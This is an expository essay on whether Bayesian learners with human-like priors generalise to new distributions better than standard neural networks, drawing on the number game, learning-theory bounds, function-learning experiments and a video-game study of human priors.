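# Do learners with human-like priors generalise better to new distributions than standard neural networks?

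## What is being compared: priors, updating and new distributions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a learning system performs on data from a different distribution than the data it learned from. A neural network is a learning system that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Standard training starts with random weights and uses gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the error. A network trained this way can do very well on new data from the same distribution and still fail on data from a different one.

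People often generalise from a few examples of a new word or rule to cases unlike any they have met. One explanation is that they start with good expectations, such as a preference for short rules and reusable parts, or for explanations in terms of objects and causes. Statisticians call such expectations a prior, meaning the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the task's data. Some researchers build human-like priors into machines, or train networks to imitate them, hoping that the learner will fail less on unfamiliar data. Whether it does depends on what counts as unfamiliar and on how else the learner differs from the standard network it is compared with.

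### Kinds of distribution shift

A training distribution is the joint probability p(x, y) that a training example has input x and correct output y. If a sorting camera learns to grade apples from pictures of one harvest in one warehouse, its training distribution is that harvest under that lighting. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines a distribution shift as any difference in this joint probability between training and test. The joint probability can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y | x) is the probability of each output given the input, which is in effect the rule the learner is trying to learn. In ordinary testing, researchers hold back a random portion of the same data, so neither factor changes.

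Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers, p(y | x), stays the same. If the camera moves to a warehouse with yellower lamps, its pictures look different, but a bruised apple should still be labelled as bruised. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, rates this as the easiest shift to handle without further training. When p(y | x) changes, the same input needs a new answer. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint when said of software but praise when said of mascara. No prior can help a learner here unless something in the input marks the change or new examples reveal it.

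Authors name these shifts differently. The language review uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which others call concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses the term only for a change in how common each outcome is, as when a disease is more frequent at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both.

Task shift occurs when a learner trained on many rules has to learn a new rule from examples, and the new rule lies outside the family that training covered. For example, a child who has practised converting miles to kilometres and pounds to kilograms has only ever had to multiply by one number, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires addition. Even with plenty of worked examples, the child may still look for a single number to multiply by.

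In a length shift, the rule stays the same but the inputs get longer. For example, a pupil who has practised adding three-digit numbers might be given two twelve-digit numbers, and has to keep carrying for longer than in practice. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of known parts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They report that standard networks can fail at both length and compositional generalisation, and that training on perfectly systematic data does not by itself make them generalise systematically.

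Formally, longer inputs and new combinations are both covariate shifts, because the rule relating inputs to outputs has not changed. They deserve separate names because a learner can cope with yellower lighting by ignoring colour, but to add twelve-digit numbers it must have learned the rule in a form that also works for longer numbers.

*TableShift* describes almost all real-world shifts as unknown mixtures of these types, and according to the healthcare framework, remedies designed for a single type cannot handle their combined effects. Success under an artificial shift of one type is therefore weaker evidence about performance in hospitals or warehouses than it may seem.

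### Bayes' rule

A learner with a prior needs a way to revise it. Bayes' rule is the revision that probability theory prescribes:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers. P(h) is the prior. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if h is true. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of h given the data. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. It cancels when two hypotheses are compared, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. This form is easier to use by hand.

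*Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) uses vision to explain the terms prior, likelihood and posterior. Many arrangements of objects, surfaces and light sources could produce the same image on the retina. The prior measures how plausible each arrangement was before the image was seen, and the likelihood measures how well the arrangement accounts for the image. In this account, seeing means inferring the posterior, which combines the two into a probability for each arrangement given the image.

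A Bayesian learner predicts something new by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by that hypothesis's posterior probability, so it does not have to choose a single hypothesis.

### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* introduced a small task that teachers of Bayesian modelling still use. A hidden computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The learner sees a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts and must judge which others it would accept.

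Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Powers of two" comes to mind at once, but "even numbers" and "numbers below 100" also fit all four. Tenenbaum's model separates these rules by their likelihood, which is the probability of the examples under each rule. If the examples are independent random picks from the numbers that the program accepts, a rule that accepts k numbers gives each pick a probability of 1/k, and n picks a probability of (1/k)ⁿ. A rule that excludes any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Up to 100 there are 6 powers of two (leaving out 1) and 50 even numbers, so the likelihoods are (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, and (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The examples are therefore about 4,800 times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

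After the single example 16, the ratio is only about 8 to 1. It grows exponentially with the number of examples, and Tenenbaum calls this preference for the smaller rule the size principle. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, describes it as a test for suspicious coincidences: four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two. Even a learner who began by thinking "even numbers" a hundred times more probable than "powers of two" would favour "powers of two" by 48 to 1 after four examples.

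The prior has hardly mattered so far, but it is needed to reject a rule that Murphy adds, "powers of two except 32". This rule accepts only five numbers, so its likelihood is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, about twice that of "powers of two". A learner using likelihood alone would therefore prefer the contrived rule, unless it had considered that rule improbable from the start. If the contrived rule has a thousandth of the prior probability of "powers of two", the plain rule ends up about 480 times more probable.

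Tenenbaum's own prior covered 5,083 hypotheses. He divided half of the weight equally among mathematical rules and the other half among intervals such as "16 to 23", giving more to medium-sized intervals. The model averaged over all the hypotheses and, like his human subjects, gave graded, similarity-like answers after one example and nearly all-or-none answers after the four powers of two.

The game tests out-of-distribution generalisation if the examples still go up to 100 but the test numbers go up to 1,000.

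| Rule | Numbers accepted up to 100 | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16, 64 | Numbers accepted from 101 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | 128, 256 and 512 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 450 numbers: 102, 104 and so on to 1,000 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 128, 256 and 512 |
| Powers of two up to 100, then every number | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | all 900 |

A learner that considers only the first two rules, and gives them equal prior probability, accepts 512 with certainty and gives 514 a probability of about 0.0002. It has generalised from small numbers to large ones. But examples from the original range can't distinguish "powers of two" from the rule in the last row of the table, "powers of two up to 100, then every number". Both rules accept the same six numbers in that range, so their likelihoods stay equal however many examples are drawn from it, and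 the odds between them stay where the prior set them. People find the hybrid rule absurd, but a machine will treat it that way only if its prior gives the rule a very low probability.

The size principle also depends on how the examples are chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the program and then reports which ones it accepts, every consistent rule has the same likelihood. Murphy works through a case with three rules of equal prior probability: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers below 100. After the same four examples, the learner still gives 88 a probability of 2/3 and 87 a probability of 1/3, and seeing more powers of two would not change these probabilities.

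### Meta-learning and in-context learning

In the number game, the modeller writes down the prior, but a network can also acquire one through training. One way is meta-learning, which trains a system on many small learning problems, each with its own examples and test questions, so that it can learn a new problem from few examples. One version searches for starting weights that need only a little gradient descent on the new problem. Another gives the network the new problem's examples as part of its input.

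In-context learning is that second kind of adaptation, in which the weights stay fixed and the network's answers change with the examples in its input. Large language models acquire this ability while learning to predict the next word in large collections of text, even though their training isn't organised as a series of small problems. Griffiths and colleagues interpret both abilities in Bayesian terms, with the trained weights as the prior and the new examples as the data.

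*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift: a change in the inputs, a change in the function that produces the outputs, and a query shift, in which the question differs from the examples supplied with it. For example, a model faces a query shift if it is given four examples with numbers below 100 and then asked about 512.

### What a fair comparison holds apart

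A standard network also has an inductive bias, so the comparison is between one kind of bias and another. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of them. A prior is one form of inductive bias. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with the string "1,2 -> 3". Told that it is valid, one learner might accept "3,4 -> 5", from a bias towards the number line, and another might accept "3,4 -> 3", from a bias towards strings that reuse the same characters. In a standard network the bias comes from the architecture, the random starting weights and gradient descent. Griffiths and colleagues call such biases generic. Nobody chose them for the task, but they determine what happens at 512, as an explicit prior would.

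Three properties of a learner can account for a difference in results: the content of its prior, the quality of its updating, and the breadth of its training. The content of the prior limits what a learner can conclude. For example, a learner that considers only unbroken intervals of numbers cannot accept 2 and 512 while rejecting 300, however well it calculates. Updating is a separate source of error because the sum in Bayes' rule is often too large to compute, so real systems approximate it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat computational limits and errors in the assumed model as two different reasons why inference falls short.

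An experiment with the number game shows that accurate updating does not guarantee a human-like prior. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a network on 100,000 practice problems sampled from Tenenbaum's model. On held-out sets of examples, its answers correlated at 0.997 with those of the exact Bayesian calculation, so its updating was almost exact. Its correlation with people's answers was only 0.65, and the exact model's was 0.66. After seeing 66 and 78, for instance, the model gave a weight of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule that most people missed or found unconvincing. Further training on human answers raised the network's correlation with people to 0.81. The shortfall lay in the model's assumptions, so even the best-known prior in the field is human-like only to a degree. However, the experiment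 measured agreement with people, who can themselves be wrong about the program.

Widening the range of training tasks can be enough to change how a network generalises. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained networks to infer simple linear rules from examples and widened the range of rules step by step. Networks trained on a narrow range failed on rules outside it. Once the range passed a certain width, still short of the full set, the networks could handle all the rules. An exact Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training range could not have generalised this way, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data. Better updating on the training prior would therefore have made these networks generalise worse.

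Many published comparisons change two of these properties at once, partly for historical reasons. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, point out that strong inductive biases have traditionally come with symbolic hypotheses, such as grammars and programs, and weak ones with networks. When a Bayesian program learner beats a network, the reason may therefore be the prior, the symbolic form of the hypotheses, or the method of searching through them. McCoy and Griffiths remove much of this ambiguity by comparing two networks that have the same architecture and learn each new task by the same procedure, but only one of which was first trained to acquire a Bayesian prior.

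Even so, that network acquired its prior by training on many sampled tasks, and the comparison network had no such training, so the two differ in the breadth of their training as well as the content of their priors. A stricter control would give the comparison network equal training under a different prior. Griffiths and colleagues describe how this could work in a thought experiment on sorting images. The same practice problems that would teach a network to group objects by shape would teach it to group them by colour if the experimenter flipped the labels on the test images.

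Separating these factors is even harder with large language models. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that language models relied more on mathematical rules in the number game than people did, and needed more examples before they generalised. Very broad training had evidently not given those models the human prior for this task. But a language model differs from a small standard network in content, updating and breadth all at once, and its training text is often not public. The language review calls tests under these conditions "assumed shift", meaning that researchers assume the test data are new to the model without checking.

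## Why the prior decides what happens outside the training data

In the number game, no amount of evidence from numbers up to 100 could separate two rules that differed only above 100. The same limit provably applies to every learner that follows Bayes' rule, on any task. This is why the prior matters more under a distribution shift than in ordinary testing, but it does not show which prior is right.

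### Equal likelihoods leave the odds where they began

Let h₁ and h₂ be two rules that give the same answer for every input the training distribution can produce. They may disagree on other inputs. If the n training examples are independent, the probability of the data under a rule h is

P(D | h) = p(x₁) p(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × p(xₙ) p(yₙ | xₙ, h)

The input frequencies p(x) do not depend on the rule. The other factors are the same for h₁ and h₂, because the two rules agree on every training input. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and Bayes' rule in its odds form reduces to

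P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

The number of examples has dropped out.

A learner trains on labelled numbers from 1 to 100 and then meets numbers from 101 to 1,000. It is choosing between "powers of two" and a milder version of the earlier hybrid rule, "powers of two up to 100, then every even number". The two rules agree on every number up to 100, but from 101 to 1,000 they disagree on 447 numbers, which are all 450 even numbers except 128, 256 and 512. If the learner starts with odds of 1,023 to 1 for "powers of two", it gives 514 a 1 in 1,024 chance of being accepted, both before training and after ten million examples. If it starts with even odds, that chance stays at one half.

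The range of the training data matters, not their quantity. Up to 1,000, the plain rule covers 9 numbers and the hybrid rule covers 456. If the four examples 2, 8, 16 and 64 were picked at random from all the numbers in that range that the program accepts, they would favour the plain rule by (456/9)⁴, or about 6.6 million to 1, because the absence of large even numbers would be evidence against the hybrid rule.

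Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. If two rules disagree on a fraction ε of inputs in the training distribution, the probability that a sample of n examples contains none of those inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 90 per cent chance of containing none if the rules disagree on one input in 10,000.

When two rules give the observed data the same probability, a preference for the simpler one beyond the training range has to come from the prior. Some accounts of Bayesian learning suggest that the prior need not favour simple rules. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as an automatic result of Bayesian model comparison. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to the one that occurred. Tenenbaum's size principle works in the same way. But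 this effect operates through the likelihood, so it cannot favour either rule when their likelihoods are equal.

### A limit on total loss

A good prior comes with a guarantee if the learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the right answer after each. The usual score for such a learner is log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 10 bits when p is 1/1,024.

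A Bayesian mixture gives a whole sequence x the probability ξ(x) = Σ w(h) P(x | h), where w(h) is the prior weight of h. If the true hypothesis h* is one of those in the sum, the total is at least as large as that one term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(h*) P(x | h*)

*The New AI* gives this inequality for a mixture over all computable hypotheses. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about loss:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x | h*) + log₂(1/w(h*))

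The left side is the learner's total log loss over the sequence. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that uses the true hypothesis from the start. The learner's total excess loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w(h*)), however long the sequence runs. If the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰, the excess loss is at most 10 bits. If that hypothesis is also deterministic, the learner can put more than half its probability on a wrong answer at most ten times, since each such error adds over 1 bit. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* showed that no other predictor can have a significantly smaller bound on expected total loss.

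The bound also covers a learner that keeps updating after a shift, because a hypothesis can describe a change partway through the sequence, as the hybrid rule does. Suppose the hybrid rule is true and has a prior weight of 1/1,024. The learner makes no noticeable errors up to 100. Then it meets 514, rejects it with great confidence, and incurs a loss of 10 bits. The correct answer eliminates "powers of two", and the learner makes no further errors.

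In this example, all 10 bits of loss fell on the first prediction after the shift. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes that the total bound only implies that expected future error eventually tends to zero, and that the bounds for single predictions are weak. No bound on future loss was known at the time for general priors. The guarantee does not cover a classifier that never receives the right answers after deployment, because it depends on that feedback. In the example, such a classifier would reject all 447 disputed numbers with the same confidence.

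If the true hypothesis has zero prior weight, log₂(1/w) is infinite and there is no guarantee. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give the example of a model that contains only straight lines. If the data follow a curve, more data make the model more certain of a wrong line. They recommend a model that can represent every hypothesis its designer thinks possible and gives more prior weight to the more likely ones.

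Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every computable hypothesis, giving each a prior weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the mixture bound then holds for any computable environment. No machine can calculate this prior exactly, and program length depends on the programming language. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that switching languages changes the lengths by at most a constant. That constant matters little over a long sequence, but it can decide the first prediction after a shift. For example, the hybrid rule would be short in a language with a single instruction for "powers of two up to 100, then every even number". A human-like prior therefore needs a human-like vocabulary as well as a preference for brevity.

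### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, seem to rule out any general advantage for one prior over another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so its average error rate over all 8 histories is one half.

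The averaging gives each history the same probability, which is itself a prior. After two tasty mornings, "tasty, tasty, tasty" and "tasty, tasty, not tasty" remain equally probable, so the first two mornings provide no information about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the more modest claim that any procedure that maps data to conclusions must have an inductive bias.

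Real data are also very unlike a uniform sample of possible data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that hardly any sequences are compressible, since at most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and tables of data, and most of the labels shrank far below their original size. The preference for regularity also carried over between fields, as networks designed for images still generalised when the researchers rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into pictures.

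The theorems thus allow a human-like prior to do better on the problems people actually face, but they rule out a proof that it does better on every problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that a learning method can be justified relative to the assumptions it starts from, but that no set of assumptions has an absolute justification. When researchers draw an experiment's test tasks from the learner's own prior, that prior is correct by construction, so success on those tasks is weak evidence about tasks from elsewhere.

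### The domain-adaptation bound

A different line of theory asks how far error can rise when a rule moves from its training data, the source, to new data, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for any rule h in a set H of rules that the learner considers. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it is

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

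Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is half the divergence, ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d, and their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

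The table applies it to a learner that has settled on "powers of two" after training on numbers up to 100. Every number in each range is equally frequent. The hybrid rule is again "powers of two up to 100, then every even number".

| Rules in H | True rule | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two; hybrid | Powers of two | 49.7% | 0 | 49.7% | 0 |
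| Powers of two; hybrid | Hybrid | 49.7% | 0 | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Powers of two; even numbers | Powers of two | 5.7% | 0 | 5.7% | 0 |
| Powers of two; even numbers | Hybrid | 5.7% | 44% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Removing the hybrid rule from H lowers ½d from 49.7 to 5.7 per cent, because the remaining two rules disagree about as often below 100 as above it. But if the hybrid rule is true, λ rises to 44 per cent and cancels the gain. A restrictive prior carries the same risk of excluding the true rule. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source from target inputs, but they cannot calculate λ without labels from the target.

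The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't show that a learner will fail, as the first row illustrates. The bound also has no term for prior weights, so it can't rank a Bayesian learner against a network that considers the same rules. For a very flexible network facing inputs from an entirely new range, ½d can approach 100 per cent, and the bound then allows any error rate.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without a small λ, similar inputs and an unchanged rule linking inputs to answers are not enough for any algorithm that lacks labelled target examples. In one of their examples, closely spaced points on a line alternate between source and target. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. No point belongs to both sets, so a single rule can label both, and the shift counts as covariate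 shift. The two input distributions are almost indistinguishable, yet the best rule for the source is wrong on nearly every target point. The learner could succeed only with a further assumption, such as an expectation that labels alternate, and a prior is one way to supply it.

### Standard networks already favour simple rules

Standard neural networks also prefer simple rules, so an explicit preference for them does not by itself give a Bayesian learner a clear advantage outside the training data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in a network with seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and therefore allow 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule the network computed. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the rule's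 complexity, measured by how far a standard compression method can shrink its list of 128 outputs. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, which cancels the fall in probability. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity, whereas a rule picked at random from the full list is almost always complex.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit such a training set perfectly. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance, while the networks generalised well when the target rule was simple. To check that the networks' preference for simple rules was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from larger random weights. Errors on simple targets rose substantially, even though the simplest rules were still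 around 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

Bayes' rule accounts for much of this. Every rule that fits the training set perfectly has a likelihood of 1, so their posterior probabilities differ only because their priors do. Mingard and colleagues combined the measured prior with an estimate of the likelihood and predicted fairly closely how complex the rules found by gradient descent would be. They saw a similar pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, though they could not calculate the likelihoods there.

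Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this behaviour is common to many flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. He relates the preference to accuracy with an established bound. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

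test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 training examples and 95 per cent confidence, a rule of prior weight 2⁻¹⁰ has a test error at most 7 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is 59 points. Both bounds assume that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. In the number game, they therefore limit the error of the plain rule and the hybrid rule only on numbers up to 100.

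These findings weaken the case for an explicit simplicity prior, because neural networks also prefer simple rules. If a network and a program learner that prefers short rules ranked all rules identically, neither would gain an advantage from its prior. But nobody has shown that their rankings agree for rules that differ only outside the training distribution. Mingard and colleagues identify a rule by its outputs on training and test inputs from the same distribution, so they count two rules that differ only on other inputs as the same rule. Their complexity measure is also only a proxy for program length. For instance, a short program can print the digits of π, but an ordinary compression method finds no pattern in them.

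Simplicity can also be the wrong preference. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature that is dependable only in the training data, and it proposes a prior against such solutions. Suppose every bruised apple in the sorting camera's training pictures lay in a blue crate. "Blue crate means bruised" is simpler than any description of a bruise, so a stronger preference for simplicity would make the camera more likely to learn that rule. A person would reject it because they know that a crate's colour doesn't bruise apples. Any advantage that learners with human-like priors have over standard networks may come more from this kind of knowledge about objects and causes than from a preference for simple rules.

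### When a human-like prior should help

In theory, a human-like prior improves generalisation when the training data fit several rules that disagree on the test inputs, and the prior favours the true rule over its rivals more strongly than the network's own bias does. If the learner receives answers after the shift, the mixture bound implies that raising the true rule's weight from 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ lowers the upper limit on total excess loss by 20 bits. Without those answers, generalisation depends on which rule has the most weight when training ends.

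The prior should matter little when the training examples cover the test inputs well. Four powers of two were enough to overturn prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "even numbers", and a larger sample would overturn much stronger odds. The prior should also matter little when the network's bias favours the same rule as the prior, or when the correct answers change and nothing in the data indicates the change.

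A human-like prior is likely to harm generalisation when the true rule is one that people find unnatural. For example, a delivery tariff that switches to a different formula above 100 kilograms has the same form as the hybrid number rule. A learner that gave this switch a prior weight of 1/1,024 would lose 10 bits on the first case that revealed it, while a learner that gave it a weight of 1/2 would lose 1 bit. If the first learner's prior excluded the switch, no amount of data would teach it the rule.

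A designer can reduce this danger by making the prior a preference instead of a strict constraint. Wilson describes networks that prefer symmetry, for example ones that tend to treat a rotated molecule like the original. They often did as well as strictly constrained networks when the symmetry was exact, and did significantly better when it was approximate or absent.

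## How people generalise beyond their examples

People's expectations also seem to be preferences that evidence can override. Psychologists study these expectations with function-learning tasks. A participant sees pairs of values from a hidden curve, learns to predict one value from the other, and then makes predictions outside the range of the examples. The examples don't determine the curve's shape there, so the predictions show what the participant expected.

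### A preference for straight lines

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews five decades of experiments on how people learn functions. People usually learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and lines more easily than curves. Outside the training range, their predictions tend towards a straight line that rises and passes through the origin. After training on a quadratic curve, people's average predictions fell between the true curve and a straight continuation of the nearest examples.

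The review also covers a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, who arranged participants in chains. The first participant learned from the experimenters' data, the second learned from the first one's predictions, and so on. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U shape or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants tended to converge on the line y = x. Each person's predictions combine the data they received with their own expectations, so the original data influence the predictions less at each step, and later predictions come to reflect the expectations that participants share.

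Lucas and colleagues expressed these expectations as a prior over four families of curves: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and other smooth curves, weighted in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. A rising line starts with about 88 per cent of the weight and a quadratic with about 1 per cent. This makes a rising line 80 times as probable as a quadratic before any examples are seen. If the examples are 8,000 times as probable under a quadratic as under a rising line, the quadratic becomes 100 times as probable as the rising line.

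Within each family, the model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. It gives the heights of a curve at any set of inputs a joint normal distribution, and a function called a kernel determines how strongly the heights at two inputs x and x′ vary together. For smooth curves the kernel is

k(x, x′) = θ₁² exp(−(x − x′)² / θ₂²)

where θ₁ sets the size of the variation and θ₂ the distance over which heights stay related. This kernel shrinks towards zero as the inputs move apart, so examples provide little information about distant points. For straight lines the kernel can be 1 + xx′, which does not fade with distance, so the examples continue to determine predictions far away. A normal prior on a line's intercept and slope gives exactly the same predictions. Lucas and colleagues use this equivalence to reconcile two older theories, one that people learn explicit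 rules and another that they generalise by similarity.

Lucas and colleagues' basic model matched people's average extrapolations closely for a line (a correlation of 0.996) and an exponential curve (0.971), but poorly for a quadratic (0.513). A version that allows the examples to come from several overlapping relationships raised the quadratic correlation to 0.957. An older model called EXAM, which always extrapolates in straight lines, did slightly better on all three curves, but it had two parameters refitted for each curve. Lucas and colleagues used one set of parameters throughout, though they chose the prior weights knowing which curves people find hard to learn.

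The preference for lines is only a default. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* compared several learning methods with people's answers in test regions and found that polynomials of the true order or higher explained the answers best.

### Curves built from parts

Many real curves combine simpler ones. Airline passenger numbers, for example, follow a rising trend with a yearly cycle. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* that people expect such combinations. They modelled this expectation with a prior that adds or multiplies up to three components, which can be lines, repeating waves or smooth curves. They compared it with a smooth-curve prior and with a "spectral mixture", a flexible prior that can approximate many patterns without using these components.

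In one experiment, 52 people saw curves drawn from the compositional prior and chose among three continuations. They picked the compositional continuation 69 per cent of the time, the spectral mixture 17 per cent and the smooth curve 14 per cent. Another 65 people saw curves drawn from the spectral mixture and still chose the compositional continuation 68 per cent of the time.

A third group of 36 people drew the missing parts of curves by hand. Between the examples, the smooth and compositional priors predicted the drawings about equally well, with average distances of 55.8 and 58.3 respectively. Beyond the examples, the compositional prior's predictions were clearly closer, with an average distance of 83.9 against 97.9 for the smooth prior. The choice between these two priors mattered mainly outside the data, as expected from Bayes' rule. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional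 inductive biases in function learning*, also report that people remember compositional curves better.

### Why neural networks also extrapolate in straight lines

Many standard networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and return the input unchanged when it is positive. In a simple network with one input, each unit therefore contributes a line with a single bend. The network's output is a sum of these lines, so it becomes a straight line far enough from the training data, where there are no more bends.

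In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the networks' predictions become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved, for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, that the slope of the predictions in any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

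Suppose such a network learns y = x² from inputs between −10 and 10, then continues in a straight line at the curve's final slope of 20. It predicts 300 for an input of 20, where the right answer is 400, and 1,900 for an input of 100, where the right answer is 10,000. More examples from the same range would not correct these errors. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

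The networks did extrapolate linear functions well when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs always had the same sign. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If a collection of pictures shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and a network trained on it may extrapolate wrongly.

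People and ReLU networks can therefore give the same straight-line answer for different reasons. People treat a line as the most probable hypothesis until the examples count against it, whereas a ReLU network extrapolates in a line because of its units, whatever evidence it gets from inside the training range. Different units produce different extrapolations. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones did not, because extra layers produce higher powers.

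Xu and colleagues did not test people, so this comparison is indirect. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* compared people and networks on one task, which involved learning how symbols map to locations and then combining those mappings for unfamiliar symbols. In the second half of the experiment, 72 per cent of people scored above chance, against 11 per cent of plain neural networks.

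### A video game without familiar cues

Function-learning tasks deliberately give people little to recognise. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know about objects. The game had platforms, ladders, spikes and a hostile pink creature, and the player had to fetch a key and then reach a door. Participants were not told the goal. The researchers changed the game's appearance or controls but kept its underlying structure, and 120 new people played each version.

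| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures disguise platforms, ladders and free space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders disguised, and no two look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
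| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

Players took longer when they could not tell objects from background than when they could not tell what the objects meant. When all the visual cues were masked, they explored almost at random. So many quit before finishing that the researchers raised the pay to encourage people to continue, and the average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

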